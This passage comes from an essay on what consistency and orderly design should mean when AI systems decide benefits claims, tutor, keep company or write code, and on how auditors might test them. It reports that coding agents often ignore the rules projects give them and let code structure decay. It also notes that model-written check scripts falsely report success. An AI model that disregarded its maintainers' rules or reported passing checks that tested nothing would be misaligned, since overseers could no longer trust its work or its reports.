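This score rose in 77 per cent of runs, and the share of redundant code rose in about as many runs. Both were at least twice as high as in 473 programs from public repositories. Agents told to write clean code produced better code at the start, but it deteriorated just as fast. More recent results from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* are mixed. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, wrote about half as much redundant code as GPT-5.5, but its score for tangled functions was slightly worse, 0.56 against 0.49. GPT-6 Astra met all the requirements set up to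 that point at only 16 per cent of stages.

Programmers want more than code that works. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 98.2 per cent of the instruction files that open-source projects write for coding agents contain rules. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues checked 2,053 such rules against the changes that agents had made. Agents always followed 54.4 per cent of the rules when they applied and never followed 37.3 per cent, although many rules had applied only once or a few times. For rules about a program's architecture, the median compliance rate was zero.

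A benchmark that ignores design can also lead people to choose the wrong agent. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8 per cent of tasks and Fable 5 solved 46.5 per cent. When solutions also had to respect the project's design preferences, Fable 5 led with 29.1 per cent, compared with 15.9 per cent for GPT-5.5.

Agents do not always make a program's structure worse. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study of Java projects that found no increase in common architectural faults after the projects adopted agents. But the evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that coding needs little order. Queloz's formula also covers only which people need that order. In a long project, the next reader of the code is often another AI session, and the disorder later causes bugs and delays for people.

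### The five uses side by side

The table follows Queloz in matching functions to dimensions. An asterisk marks an application that goes beyond him.

| Use | Function and main dimensions | Who needs the order* | Test* | What an explanation must add* | Failure* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits or court decision | Criticism: principledness, consistency | Claimants, defendants, appeal bodies | Reword files, change relevant facts, compare matched pairs | The true reason, and what would have changed the result | It refuses Ana and pays Ben |
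| Scientific hypothesis | Acceptance and understanding: all five | Researchers in the field | Predict an experiment on which rival hypotheses disagree | The evidence for it, and what would refute it | It fits the data only because it leaves out an awkward result |
| Tutor | Learning and understanding: coherence, parsimony | Pupils and their teachers | Ask about one topic at several levels, and test pupils weeks later | What the lesson has simplified | Pupils have to unlearn a rule |
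| Companion | Seeming to have a mind: consistency | The user | Talk for several weeks and check what it retains | What kind of system it is | It forgets a death, or persuades the user that it loves them |
| Long-running coding agent | Criticism and understanding: principledness, coherence, parsimony* | Maintainers and later AI sessions | Have it extend its own code repeatedly, and check the project's rules | Design choices and assumptions that the tests do not cover | Every test passes, but the next feature requires a rewrite |

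### Where to set the pass mark

Human performance is an obvious starting point for setting a standard of consistency. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined decisions on whether to release defendants on a personal bond, and found that most judges decided similar cases the same way 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Some of the differences may have been justified, since the cases were not identical. Even so, an office that required only this level of consistency from an AI system would be accepting outcomes that depend heavily on luck.

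A small percentage can also be worse than it looks. Suppose a system grants money to 9 per cent of complainants. If it chose them by lottery, two versions of the same complaint would get different results

2 × 0.09 × 0.91 ≈ 0.16,

or 16 per cent of the time. A disagreement rate of 6 per cent would then be more than a third of the way from perfect stability to a lottery. Auditors should therefore report this comparison along with the raw figure.

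The office may not need a single number for the whole system. It could run every file through the system in two wordings and send a clerk any file that gets different results. At the rates Priest found, about three to six files in a hundred would go to a clerk.

### Scores that mislead

When an office scores systems on several dimensions, setting a minimum for whatever the use most requires and comparing the other dimensions only among systems that reach it is safer than averaging the scores. An assistant with 10 points for parsimony and 2 for consistency has the same average as one with 6 for each, but its parsimony would not make up for its inconsistency for Ana.

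Developers can also improve a score without improving the decisions behind it. In Priest's study, rewriting all complaints in one plain style before the decision cut one model's gap between education levels by 94 per cent. The rewriting did not make individual decisions more stable, and it reversed two of the gaps in another system.

Checks can also be wrong. Voria and colleagues had a language model write scripts to test whether agents obeyed each rule, but only 71.3 per cent of the scripts in an inspected sample tested the rule correctly. Most of the scripts also reported success when a change had nothing to do with the rule. The researchers tried to exclude these cases. An auditor who counted them would credit agents with obeying rules that never applied.

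The most serious problem is a system that is consistently wrong. The Australian algorithm treated everyone's yearly income as if it were earned evenly over the year. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) shows how to distinguish consistent errors from consistently correct answers. It tested two models repeatedly on 30 questions about contracts. One model gave the same answer every time on 24 questions, but three of those answers were wrong. The other did so on 25, and four were wrong. Each model was therefore consistently right on only 21 questions.

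Using a second model as a check may not help, because models tend to agree with one another. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that models, even from different families, disagreed with one another much less on legal questions than people did. Models can also share a standard that nobody chose. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), models ranked ways of dividing goods in the same order as people did but applied a stricter threshold for what counts as fair. That threshold stayed stable when the wording changed, so an office that measured only stability would not detect the difference from people's judgments.

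### Who would do the checking

Claimants cannot compare files, because each sees only one. Appeals reach few cases, and *Due Process on Hold* (2026) argues that fairness and accuracy in US food benefits depend on how the whole system performs, not on rare appeals. The office has all the files, but it also has an interest in a favorable result. The check therefore falls to an outside auditor with access to the records and permission to run the assistant on altered files. The auditor would need to compare Ana's file with Ben's without revealing either claimant's details to the other.

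Full access to the evidence appears to help challenges to automated benefits systems succeed. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists legal and political challenges that succeeded and in which the evidence became fully available, including those over the Australian scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In Indiana, the evidence did not become fully available, and a challenge to the automated welfare system failed. But California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment benefits even though the evidence had not become fully available. Disclosure may also be easier to force when a case is already strong.

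AI could make the auditor's job easier. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that AI could find inconsistent decisions in similar cases, and that if one or a few systems made the decisions, auditors could evaluate them more rigorously than they can evaluate a staff of human officials. But a mistake in such a system would affect everyone whose case it decides, so the auditor should be in place before the decisions are moved.

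### What current rules already ask

US regulators screen for discrimination with the four-fifths rule, which flags a procedure if one group's success rate is less than 80 per cent of another's. Suppose a system pays 9 per cent of complainants with degrees and 8.5 per cent of those without. The ratio is about 0.94, so the system passes. A lottery would also pass because it treats groups equally, even though it treats individuals arbitrarily. Priest therefore wants audits to report differences between groups separately from the instability of individual decisions.

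Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy and robustness throughout their lifetime. An office could satisfy this with an assistant that is right equally often every year, even if its mistakes include pairs like Ana and Ben.

The broader standard would also require comparing related cases, stating the principle behind each decision, and checking that the principle actually produced the decision. Most of the office's extra work would be record-keeping. The office would have to store the rule behind every decision in a form that lets someone search for other claimants to whom the same rule should have applied.
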